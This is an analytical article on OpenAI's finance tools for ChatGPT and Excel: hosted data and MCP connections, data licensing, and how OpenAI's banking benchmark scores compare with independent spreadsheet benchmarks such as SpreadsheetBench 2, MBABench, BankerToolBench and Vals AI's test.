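OpenAI says that MCP connections to data providers can be hard to use effectively, and that hosting the data improves accuracy, speed and citations. The faults at Kensho and the ambiguous years make the first claim believable. But GPT-5.2 reached 89.2% through MCP in Kim and Huang's test, so the standard can work well when the server and the model suit each other. OpenAI published no test comparing hosted data with MCP on the same questions. Hosting also puts OpenAI between the bank and the data provider, which is probably part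 of its appeal to OpenAI.

The product still uses MCP. OpenAI said it had tested and improved the connections to S&P Global and FactSet, and it offers more than 50 connections. In September, OpenAI said it was still working with S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, MSCI, Factiva and Moody's on shared sign-in for banks with existing subscriptions. Each provider would recognise the user's ChatGPT login and open the data that the user's contract covers, so the user would not need a separate S&P login.

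Forlini also reported that banks could connect Bloomberg subscriptions. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Bloomberg, which A-Team Insight describes as more cautious than its rivals about opening its data to outside assistants. A bank should confirm that the connection is available before relying on it.

The new citations link to a particular table or passage and highlight it. OpenAI's example is adjusted EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding selected costs. The banker can open the company's reconciliation, see which costs it excluded and decide whether to accept them in a valuation. For the small company, the reconciliation would show the 5 spent on the warehouse. This is better than a link to a whole filing because it helps the banker notice when a figure is for the right company and year but the wrong measure, the error that a link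 to a whole filing helps least with.

Administrators can also publish the firm's Excel, Word and PowerPoint templates, so ChatGPT builds a valuation model or a client presentation in the house format. OpenAI describes teams creating a workbook in ChatGPT and refining it in their office software, but doesn't say whether the detailed citations stay with the workbook or whether the Excel panel can search the hosted data. Joseph Kim, who leads the product, told reporters that dashboards coded by ChatGPT might replace some of the work of changing numbers in Excel. A dashboard may be easier to use, but a reviewer would need another way to inspect the calculations that Excel shows in its cells.

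### What the providers gain and risk

Connecting to ChatGPT lets data providers reach customers who are starting to work there. LSEG wants its data available in any AI system its clients use, according to PYMNTS's *LSEG Brings Market Data Into ChatGPT*. Daloopa's chief executive, Thomas Li, called the ChatGPT connection a "tremendous opportunity" to widen access to Daloopa's data. MCP also lets providers serve OpenAI's rivals, and TheWinCentral reports that LSEG and Moody's supply Copilot in Excel too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) points out that the data providers can earn money whichever AI company wins the banks' business.

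Press releases give less attention to the risks that data providers take by connecting to ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT tools for financial services* described the March launch as a sign that chatbots were becoming the centres of data systems. An analyst who gets every figure through ChatGPT has less reason to open a provider's own software, and may care less which provider supplied the figure. A-Team Insight argues that the connection itself gives a provider little advantage now that its competitors have one too.

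Hosting increases that risk, because the bank can get the data without signing a contract with the provider. OpenAI did not name S&P Global, FactSet, Moody's or MSCI among the providers of its hosted data, and LSEG contributed its news but kept its wider data behind subscriptions. The larger providers probably want to keep their direct relationship with the banks, though some may not have agreed terms yet. They may also worry about their data being used to train models. S&P Global stressed that its app does not expose its datasets for training. OpenAI plans to train its models to find, interpret and use the hosted data, which does not necessarily mean training them on the data itself.

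Licences are a more immediate problem because data contracts can limit who may see a figure, whether the firm may store results based on it and whether a client may receive them. A-Team Insight asks whose identity an agent uses when it requests data, since a request from a shared software account may not show which employee will read the answer. It found that large providers had explained little about how they pass each user's rights through MCP.

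Excel makes this harder because people share workbooks. An analyst with an LSEG licence can fetch a bond price, put it in a cell and email the file to a colleague who has no licence. LSEG has started to adapt its licensing systems to AI. *Firms get AI access to LSEG data via DataBP admin layer* (Bowie, 2026) reports that an expanded agreement lets customers' AI tools request and evaluate LSEG data and keep fuller records. Those records can help the firm establish who requested the bond price, but it still has to control who receives the workbook.

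## What OpenAI's own tests measured

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-5.4 could build a workbook that calculates correctly was an internal test of investment banking work. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87.3% on it in March 2026, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.2 and 43.7% for GPT-5.

### The investment banking benchmark

The tasks involve building spreadsheet models of the kind a junior analyst at an investment bank might produce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives two examples. One is a three-statement model of a Fortune 500 company, with proper formatting and citations. The other is a leveraged buyout model for a take-private, a deal in which investors buy all the shares of a listed company, largely with borrowed money.

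Both examples involve building a workbook from scratch. OpenAI has not indicated that the benchmark tests editing an existing workbook, which is the more common task in finance.

The 87.3% figure is the mean score across tasks, not the share of workbooks that a bank could use. Ten workbooks would average 87.3% if eight scored 100%, one scored 73% and one scored zero, but also if all ten scored 87.3% and none was perfect.

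Partial credit suits an exam better than a financial model, because a fault that loses only one mark can make the whole workbook unsafe. If a marking scheme had twenty equal items, and one was that revenue responds to the growth rate, the small company's workbook with the typed 105 could satisfy the other nineteen and score 95%. It would still show a profit of 42 after revenue had fallen by a tenth.

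An average score can differ widely from a pass rate. OpenAI has published results from Model ML, a customer that sells AI software to finance teams. Slide decks made by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored 59.9% overall, but only 43.3% of them passed the check for professional readiness.

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it ran the banking benchmark.

| Detail | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
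| Tasks | A general description and two examples |
| Number of tasks | Nothing |
| Graders | Nothing |
| Marking scheme | Nothing, though the tasks call for formatting and citations |
| A human analyst's score | Nothing |
| Software around the model | A "research environment" |

The number of tasks matters because it determines how far one bad workbook can move the result. With 20 tasks, a single complete failure lowers the score by five points, and with 500 it lowers it by 0.2. Anthropic at least gave a rough size for its own in-house finance test, about 50 use cases, in *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6*. The missing human score is a bigger gap. A good analyst might get 95% or 75% under the same marking scheme, and 87.3% would mean something different in each case.

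OpenAI probably didn't run the benchmark in the Excel add-in. It published scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, three months before it released the add-in, and a fair comparison with GPT-5.4 would need the same set-up. So the 87.3% is best read as a score for the language model. The add-in can fail in other ways, such as by sending the model the wrong part of a large workbook.

Some of the rise since GPT-5.2 may come from different settings. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest level of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers, and ran GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower level on professional tasks. But more effort doesn't always help. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI sells for the most complex tasks, scored 83.6%, below the ordinary GPT-5.4, so a gap of three or four points on this benchmark may be noise. The 18.9-point rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4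 is too big to be noise, and GPT-5.4 was almost certainly much better at these tasks.

### The part played by former bankers

OpenAI had paid experts to help with this kind of work. In *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, El Chmouri (2025) reported for Bloomberg that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train its models in a project code-named Mercury. They included former employees of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Applicants interviewed with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on modelling.

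Those who passed earned $150 an hour to write requests and build the matching Excel models, for deals such as restructurings and stock market listings. OpenAI expected one model a week. A reviewer commented on each, and the contractor fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. The instructions covered even margin sizes and italics for percentages, which may help explain why OpenAI's AI models improved at formatting as well as arithmetic.

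A spokesperson told El Chmouri that outside experts help OpenAI "to improve and evaluate" its models. Using experts for both jobs is reasonable, but the same people, or the same style of financial model, may have shaped both the training material and the test. OpenAI has not said whether Mercury's contractors wrote or graded the banking benchmark. If they did, some of the gain could reflect familiarity with one group's conventions, though a bank with similar conventions would still benefit.

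Another result in the same announcement suggests that the improvement was fairly narrow. On FinanceAgent v1.1, an outside benchmark of financial research, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0%, down from 59.5% for GPT-5.2. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but a model that had become much better at finance in general should have gained on both tests.

Practitioners still have a role in training. OpenAI said in September that its work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore would inform post-training, the stage when a developer teaches a model to do particular jobs well.

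### GDPval and how ties count

OpenAI has been much more open about GDPval, a test that covers many kinds of office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to compare AI models with experienced professionals on the professionals' own work. They chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

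The model receives a request, often with reference files, and must return a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Another professional from the same occupation compares it with the human expert's version, with both unlabeled, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The graders could sometimes guess the source, for example when Grok, a model from xAI, referred to itself by name.

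GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of its comparisons and lost 17.0%, while GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% and lost 29.1%. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also published the share of clear wins, 49.8%, which leaves 21.1% ties. GPT-5.2 scored 61.0% on a version of the measure that allowed no ties. OpenAI gave only the combined figure for GPT-5.4, so its share of clear wins is unknown.

These verdicts reflect professional taste as well as accuracy. Two experts grading the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time. If one called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half agreement. Two people picking winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Averaging many comparisons makes the overall score steadier than any single verdict.

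A win or loss doesn't show whether a spreadsheet is correct or usable. One grader praised an especially good piece of work from GPT-5.2 but noted that it still had minor errors. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic.

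GDPval also makes the job easier than it usually is at a bank. Each request contains everything the model needs, and the requirements don't change partway through. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software. The 83.0% covers work outside finance too, such as urgent care schedules and short videos. Finance supplies at most 25 of the 220 public tasks, since the researchers took five occupations from each sector and published five tasks for each occupation.

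OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as professionals, at less than 1% of the cost. That comparison leaves out the time spent checking the result. In the original study, graders took 109 minutes on average to assess work that took a professional 404 minutes to produce. The researchers calculated how long a task would take if a professional tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the whole task if it wasn't good enough. GPT-5 took about 5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. The expected total was therefore 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working without the model.

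A better model reduces the time spent redoing work but not the time spent reviewing it. Even if every result were good enough, 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to about 3.7 times. This calculation slightly understates the gain from AI, because a manager would normally review a human analyst's work too.

### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

At launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning* also gave a banking score for Anthropic's leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 64.1%, below both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's written announcements don't include this figure, but The Decoder named OpenAI as its source, and the other four scores in its table match OpenAI's own. The figure is therefore probably genuine and most likely came from a chart.

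It is harder to judge whether the comparison was fair. OpenAI built the benchmark and had worked with finance professionals to improve its own model on similar tasks. It didn't explain what tools or level of effort it gave Claude. For GDPval, OpenAI's researchers ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so it could use its file-creation feature. They reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, ahead of GPT-5, and that Claude also beat GPT-5 on spreadsheet files. OpenAI is evidently willing to publish results that favour a competitor, but the banking announcement, unlike the GDPval paper, doesn't let readers check the method.

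GPT-5.4 had a much smaller lead in an outside test from the same week. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rated models on real-world work tasks, using its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and access to files. GPT-5.4 had an Elo rating of 1667 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1606. On the usual Elo scale, a 61-point lead means winning about 59% of comparisons. The test covers general office work, so it doesn't contradict a larger lead in banking spreadsheets, but it is a reason not to treat the 23-point gap as a measure of the models' general ability.

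### Fewer factual errors, from an unknown starting point

OpenAI also reported that individual claims from GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those from GPT-5.2, and that whole responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures are relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A 33% reduction could mean that the share of false claims fell from 15% to 10%, or from 3% to 2%.

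The improvement is smaller for whole responses because a single false claim makes the whole response count as containing an error. Suppose a response makes ten claims and each has a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. About 80% of responses then contain an error. Cutting the chance by a third, to 10%, lowers that share to about 65%, a relative fall of about 19%. A workbook with hundreds of figures is more like a whole response than a single claim.

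OpenAI took the prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. This is a good way to find hard questions, but it may overstate the newer model's improvement. If most of the errors came from GPT-5.2, the test consists mostly of questions that GPT-5.2 had already got wrong, and a different model could do better on them without being more accurate overall. OpenAI didn't say which model made the errors.

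In December, OpenAI had reported that 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers were free of errors when it could search the web. That figure can't serve as the missing baseline because OpenAI described the questions only as ChatGPT queries and didn't say they were ones with flagged errors. Other language models checked the answers for errors, and OpenAI warned that those models could also make mistakes. A test of factual claims also gives a bank little evidence about whether a workbook's formulas are right.

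### Scores since March 2026

The add-in moved to GPT-5.5 in May. OpenAI had tested that model on the same benchmarks a few weeks earlier and reported the results in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Investment banking benchmark | GDPval, wins or ties | FinanceAgent v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 38.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.1% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 70.9% | 59.5% |
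| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.3% | 70.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 84.9% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained only 1.2 points on the banking benchmark, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 88.6%. OpenAI gave no banking score for Claude Opus 4.7, the newer Anthropic model in the comparison. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on FinanceAgent with 64.4%.

OpenAI stopped reporting the banking benchmark after GPT-5.5, so it has published no banking score for any newer model the add-in may now use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, and *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, both omit the benchmark and OpenAI's own GDPval score. OpenAI hasn't given a reason, but the most likely one is that scores had flattened near 88%, so the benchmark no longer separated one model from the next.

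The replacement tests leave more room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53% on Big Finance Bench. On a second version of GDPval-AA, it was rated 1,748, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1,760) but far ahead of GPT-5.5 (1,494). On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's models were still getting better at office work even though their banking scores were flat in the spring.

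OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra achieves the best results available in finding financial information, reasoning about it and producing finished documents. Model ML found it more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol at financial calculations and retrieving information from documents. Model ML is an OpenAI customer, but it has a practical reason to rank models accurately because it uses the test to decide which company's model should handle each job.

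## What independent benchmarks found

Outside researchers have found that AI models get most of a workbook right but rarely all of it. In one benchmark, the best model got about 90% of the required cells right on financial modelling tasks but completed only a third of the workbooks without an error. In another, bankers judged none of the AI work ready to send to a senior colleague without changes.

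Most of these tests, like OpenAI's own, are probably better evidence about the language models than about the Excel add-in. Two benchmarks included the add-in but tested it less thoroughly than they tested the models.

### Large workbooks in SpreadsheetBench 2

Earlier spreadsheet benchmarks mostly tested small tasks. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains 912 questions from online Excel forums, such as how to extract part of a text string from each cell in a column. AI agents now do well on such questions. Sigurðarson (2026) reported in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* that the spreadsheet company GRID's agent scored 91.25% on a verified set of 400.

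The 321 tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026, are much closer to an analyst's work, with workbooks averaging 11.8 sheets. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours building the tasks from company filings and other public financial data. They made a complete, correct workbook first, then removed part of it or planted errors in it. Two reviewers who had not worked on a task then tried to solve it using only the instructions and the input file. The team dropped about 80 of its roughly 400 candidate tasks, so there is good reason to trust the answer key.

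The benchmark has two main scores. Cell accuracy is the share of cells needing change that end up with the right value. Whole-task accuracy is the share of tasks in which every cell of the finished workbook is right, including cells the model should have left alone. For charts, an AI model checks a picture of the chart against a list of requirements, and the chart counts as correct if it scores above 70%, according to the benchmark's website.

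| Kind of task | Tasks | Average cells to change | Claude Opus 4.6, cells right | Claude Opus 4.6, tasks right | GPT-5.2, cells right | GPT-5.2, tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% | 83.84% | 35.05% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% | 87.07% | 33.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% | 39.07% | 8.00% |
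| Charts | 24 | 88.3 | Not used | 62.50% | Not used | 45.83% |
| All tasks | 321 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% | 69.85% | 26.79% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among the eight models, and GPT-5.2 ranked second. This part of the test did not include GPT-5.4, the model that powered the add-in at launch.

Debugging was by far the hardest job. The models weren't told where the errors were or what kind they were, much like someone who inherits a colleague's file. One kind of planted error is a number buried inside a formula, like the `=B1*1.05` that fixes the growth rate at 5%. On tasks with that error, Opus 4.6 got 39.5% of the affected cells right and GPT-5.2 got 31.3%. Both did even worse on errors that Excel displays, such as #REF!, where Opus 4.6 got 18.4% and GPT-5.2 got 22.3%. Excel shows that a reference is broken, but the model still has to work out what the formula used to refer to. OpenAI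 recommends its add-in for this kind of repair.

Cell accuracy compares calculated values, so a hardcoded 105 counts as correct if the answer is 105. The benchmark can therefore miss hardcoded numbers that should be formulas, which won't update when the assumptions change.

### How a few errors spoil most workbooks

Whole-task accuracy falls quickly as workbooks grow. If a model gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and errors in different cells are independent, it has about a 31% chance (0.999^1,164.5) of completing a task that changes 1,164.5 cells without an error. To complete 90% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get about 99.991% of cells right.

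Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of cells right on the financial modelling tasks. If its errors were independent, its chance of getting even a small task of 73 cells entirely right would be less than one in 2,000. Yet it completed 34 of the 100 tasks perfectly, so its errors must cluster in particular workbooks. The other 66 tasks must have averaged about 84% of cells right.

We should expect errors to cluster because cells in a financial model depend on one another. If next year's revenue is wrong in the small company's workbook, costs and profit are wrong too, so a single mistake by the AI model produces three wrong values.

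Opus 4.6 failed a *SpreadsheetBench 2* task that required calculating the debt-to-equity ratio in a workbook about Procter & Gamble. It copied part of the formula from a neighbouring ratio that included short-term borrowing, which the workbook's debt-to-equity ratio leaves out. One result came out as 0.4591 instead of the answer key's 0.2265. The model still got 88.24% of the cells right on that task, but the error made the company's debt look about twice as large relative to its equity.

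In another workbook, the model had to find double-counted figures. It found all three errors but corrected only two, because it treated the third as a matter of judgement. It got 89.74% of the cells right. A reviewer who saw only that score might expect many small errors rather than one that the model had found and left in place.

The worst case was a model of a bank. Opus 4.6 wrote formulas that were correct in principle, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but they pointed to the wrong rows, and only 3 of the 73 cells were right. When the researchers analysed Opus 4.6's failures, they found that it most often looked at too little of the workbook before editing or changed the wrong cells. OpenAI advises asking for a plan that names the sheets and ranges, which is a sensible precaution against both errors.

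Reviewers can repair clustered errors more easily than scattered ones, since correcting one formula can fix hundreds of cells. But clustered errors can also be harder to notice, because the wrong cells are consistent with one another.

### The add-in on 30 tasks

The researchers also tested four spreadsheet products, including ChatGPT for Excel and Anthropic's Claude for Excel. These products could not be connected to the automatic test, so people had to operate them by hand, which limited the comparison to 30 tasks, ten each of financial modelling, debugging and charts. The operators gave each product only the instructions and the input file.

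Claude for Excel scored highest among the products, at 15.4%, so ChatGPT for Excel scored no higher than that. None of the products beat the leading models running in the researchers' own harness. The result is poor but also imprecise, because with 30 tasks, a score of 15.4% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 32%. The sample also left out the template tasks, on which the models had done fairly well.

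*SpreadsheetBench 2* does not specify which language model ChatGPT for Excel used. The benchmark's website dates its main results to 26 March, when the add-in ran on GPT-5.4. If the operators tested the products later, the add-in may have been running GPT-5.5, which OpenAI introduced in the add-in on 5 May.

The researchers were independent of OpenAI, but some worked for a competitor. Most of the academic authors are at Renmin University of China, and the other affiliations include Shortcut AI, which makes an AI spreadsheet tool for Excel and Google Sheets. Shortcut staff also helped prepare the data. In October 2025, Shortcut (2025) advertised that its tool ranked first on the original SpreadsheetBench, ahead of Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic says the tool runs on Claude.

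This is a reason for caution about the product comparison, which depended on human operators and the choice of 30 tasks. It matters less for the main results, because the team gave every model the same tasks and tools and compared the cells with a fixed answer. Shortcut's product was not among the four.

### Correct numbers without formulas

A second benchmark, *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with hardcoded values. It tests AI agents on building complete workbooks for tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training course for bankers. One task is to model the purchase of an invented company, Macrohard, and calculate the investors' return over ten years. The researchers, most of them at Columbia Business School, first published the work in May and had added newer agents by August.

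Each workbook was marked on 17 criteria under three headings. Accuracy covers whether the agent completed the task and got the right results. Formula covers hardcoded values, formulas too long to follow, and calculations that break when someone adds a row or enters a zero. Format covers things like colours, units and sheet order. An agent that pastes in a correct answer instead of a formula can therefore pass on accuracy and fail on formulas, and a bank would judge the workbook the same way.

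An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether each workbook passed each criterion. The researchers compared its decisions with 408 made by experts on eight tasks, each attempted by three products, including ChatGPT for Excel. The judge agreed with the experts 92% of the time. Because most decisions may have been passes, the researchers also calculated its accuracy on passes and failures separately and averaged the two, which gave 88%. That is good enough to compare agents across many tasks. But on hardcoded values in ChatGPT for Excel's workbooks, the judge agreed with the experts on only six of the eight tasks, so a single verdict on this fault needs a human check.

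The researchers' inspection is stronger evidence on that point. They found that ChatGPT for Excel, Claude for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to enter values where they should have used formulas. The values were usually correct, and Yen and colleagues suggest that the agents calculated them elsewhere but failed to express the calculations in the spreadsheet. OpenAI describes the opposite design, in which the add-in writes formulas and Excel calculates. The researchers noticed the problem especially on harder tasks, but they don't report how often it happened in each product.

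ChatGPT for Excel reliably gave the right final answers on easy and medium tasks. On one medium task about customer lifetime value, its answers were right but it left out supporting steps that the reference solution included, so a manager would have had to rebuild the calculation to check it. On a hard task, the add-in gave wrong answers and left two important sheets empty. In another case, it built a working model and an answer sheet but never filled in the answers.

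A workbook with correct answers typed in instead of calculated with formulas is more dangerous than an obviously empty sheet, because it looks finished and matches the answer key.

The add-in scored lower overall than Claude's ordinary web version running Opus 4.6, which scored lower than the best agents using newer models. Yen and colleagues don't say when they tested it, but they consulted OpenAI's product page on 1 May, while the add-in was still in beta, so they most likely tested it on GPT-5.4. A later test might well give a better result.

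The test conditions may also have favoured the add-in a little. The competition tasks are public, and their solutions may be online. The researchers blocked web access for the coding agents but don't mention doing so for the add-in. They also allowed up to three retries when an agent failed, whereas a user would have to notice the failure and start again.

Even the best agents scored much lower on harder tasks. On easy tasks, which someone without deep financial knowledge could usually do, the top score was 92.4 out of 100, by Anthropic's Claude Code. On medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates needed an experienced modeller's help to do, the top score was 72.6, by OpenAI's Codex. These agents used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than GPT-5.4. A bank that tries the add-in on a simple budget could easily overestimate how well it will handle a buyout model.

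### The harness matters as well as the model

OpenAI makes both Codex and the Excel add-in, but only Codex did well in *MBABench*. Part of the difference must come from the newer model in Codex. But Yen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in a harness they built, and each model did substantially worse there than in its developer's software.

This is partly because the researchers' harness made the model enter formulas one cell at a time. Opus 4.6 needed 3,138 commands for one task, whereas Codex and Claude Code can write a short program that fills thousands of cells. The harness also resent large parts of the workbook to the model on every round, which left less room for other material, and recalculation sometimes took so long that it damaged the last formulas. The experiment shows that a poor harness can hold back a strong model, but not that harnesses generally matter more than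 models. The researchers acknowledge that they can't see inside the commercial products.

In a cleaner but small comparison, *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested a single model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 tasks. Cell accuracy varied by only about four percentage points, but whole-task accuracy ranged from 8.66% in two general programming tools to 15.45% in the researchers' own harness. Harnesses with similar cell accuracy can therefore differ nearly twofold in the number of workbooks they complete correctly.

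A better language model will not necessarily fix the add-in's faults. In *MBABench*, the Excel add-ins did worse than the ordinary chat versions of the same models, even though they worked directly in the workbook. If an add-in sends the model too little of a large workbook, or makes it easier to paste in a result than to write a formula, a new model may keep making the same kind of error. A score for GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 is therefore only indirect evidence of how well ChatGPT for Excel performs.

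### What bankers would send

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest outside equivalent to OpenAI's investment banking test. It drew on 502 current and former investment bankers, of whom 172 built the tasks and the rest took part in surveys or interviews. Each of the 100 tasks is based on a job that one of the bankers had done. The tasks took people five hours on average and up to 21 hours. The paper has been accepted for NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, according to *Work Agents* (2026).

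A task begins with a request like one a senior banker might send. The agent gets a folder of documents and can look up market data and company filings through MCP, the standard that also connects ChatGPT to data providers. It may have to choose which companies to compare or which method to use. The finished work can include several files, such as an Excel model and a slide deck presenting its results, and the figures have to match across them.

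Bankers wrote a marking scheme for each task, with 150 criteria on average. A minor criterion might be worth 1 or 3 points, a major one 5 and a critical one 10. An AI agent marks the files and can open a workbook to inspect its formulas. It agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with each other (84.6%).

GPT-5.4 ranked first among nine models but failed nearly half of the criteria. The researchers then measured in several ways how much of the work a bank could use.

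| Measure of GPT-5.4's work | Result |
|---|---|
| Criteria passed on technical correctness | 57% |
| Tasks scoring high enough to count as acceptable | 16% |
| Tasks acceptable in all three attempts | 13% |
| Tasks passing every critical criterion | 2% |
| Work that bankers rated ready to send as it was | 0% |

"Acceptable" here means roughly that a banker would make only light edits before sending the work to a senior colleague. The researchers asked bankers to rate some of the AI work on a five-point scale without the marking scheme, then found the score that best matched the top two ratings. The 16% is therefore an estimate from scores, while the zero comes from bankers reviewing the work directly.

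Work can score highly and still be unusable, because failing a critical criterion loses only 10 points in a scheme with about 150 criteria. Lau and colleagues report that even work scoring above 95% may not be ready for a client.

These results are for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, so they don't measure the Excel add-in either. They also aren't limited to spreadsheets, since 27 of the 100 tasks mainly involve client and marketing materials. Most of the authors work for Handshake AI, which supplied the bankers from its own network and presents the benchmark as useful for training models. The company has some interest in showing that models still need experts' help, but it has published the tasks, marking schemes and marking software, so other researchers can check the result, which they can't do with OpenAI's benchmark.

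### Results with later models

The best recent evidence comes from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), last updated on 20 October. It tests agents on 51 private tasks that would each take an expert at least five hours. An agent does every task twice. In one version, it fills in a prepared workbook and is scored on the share of marked cells with the right value. In the other, it builds the workbook from scratch, and an AI judge gives partial credit for numbers, formulas and presentation. Vals AI recalculates every workbook in Excel before marking it.

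| Model | Overall | Prepared workbook | Built from nothing | Number checks | Formula checks | Presentation checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.54% | 61.8% | 66.8% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.34% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 60% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.70% | 74.8% | 69.1% | 60% | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.67% | 80.8% | 72.6% | 64% | 89% | 81% |

The last three columns cover only the workbooks built from scratch. Fable 5.1 scored highest of the 77 models. OpenAI's models improved a good deal between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not clearly after that. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.77%, and with 51 tasks, a difference of one or two points may be chance. Most of the improvement was in filling in prepared workbooks. On the number checks, GPT-6 Astra scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5.

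Formula checks passed much more often than number checks because a formula only has to refer to the right cells. In the small company's workbook, `=B4-B5` is the right formula for profit even if the revenue in B4 is wrong, so the formula can pass when the profit figure fails. Yen and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in the Excel add-in, where the numbers were usually right but the formulas were missing. OpenAI's newer models can evidently write formulas in a suitable harness, so the add-in's hardcoding probably came from its harness, its older model or both. Only a new test of the add-in would show whether the problem is gone.

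The AI models were weakest on buyouts and on discounted cash flow models, which value a company from its forecast cash flows. GPT-6 Astra scored 62% and 64% on these, compared with 83% on mergers and acquisitions. Vals AI notes that both are long chains of linked calculations, so an early mistake spreads. It also warns that a high score means substantial but incomplete work.

The appeal for a bank is a cheap first draft. GPT-6 Astra took about 13 minutes and cost $5.83 per test. An analyst who then spent two hours checking and repairing the workbook could still finish much sooner than one who spent five hours building it, provided the first analyst found the errors.

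In another late result, Model ML, the OpenAI customer, reported that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 in all five categories of its own test, while Vals AI found Fable 5.1 five points ahead. Both results can be right because Model ML also tests slide decks and finding information in documents. But Vals AI's result is more relevant to building workbooks, and Vals AI publishes results for every major developer.

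LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* page lists a score of 0.761 for the Chinese model MiniMax M3, far above GPT-5.4's result in the original paper. The page lists no other models and doesn't describe the test set-up. MiniMax M3 scored 47.76% on Vals AI's benchmark, well below GPT-5.5, so the 0.761 probably comes from different test conditions. That score isn't good evidence that models have solved the bankers' tasks.

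### How OpenAI's 87.3% fits with these results

OpenAI's 87.3% for GPT-5.4 is an average score, while the lowest figures from independent benchmarks are the percentage of work that had no serious error. The same model can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

| Model and test | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI's banking benchmark | Average mark | 68.4% |
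| GPT-5.2, SpreadsheetBench 2 modelling tasks | Cells right | 87.07% |
| GPT-5.2, SpreadsheetBench 2 modelling tasks | Workbooks entirely right | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's banking benchmark | Average mark | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.4, BankerToolBench | Tasks passing every critical criterion | 2% |

The two SpreadsheetBench 2 figures for GPT-5.2, 87% and 33%, come from the same workbooks and can both be correct.

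An average score can be much higher than the share of workbooks that pass every check. If a workbook must pass 20 critical checks before a bank can use it, and GPT-5.4 has an independent 87.3% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 20 only about 7% of the time. In practice errors cluster, so the true share would probably be higher, but it could still be far below 87.3%.

Scoring doesn't explain the whole difference, however. BankerToolBench also gives partial credit, and GPT-5.4 earned only a little over half of the available marks. The benchmark's tasks are probably harder, because the agent has to find its own data, make choices that the request leaves open and keep several files consistent. A scheme with 150 criteria also leaves many ways to lose marks. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at higher reasoning effort, in its own research environment. The training material from former bankers may also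 have helped the model more on OpenAI's test than on someone else's. Without OpenAI's tasks and marking scheme, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

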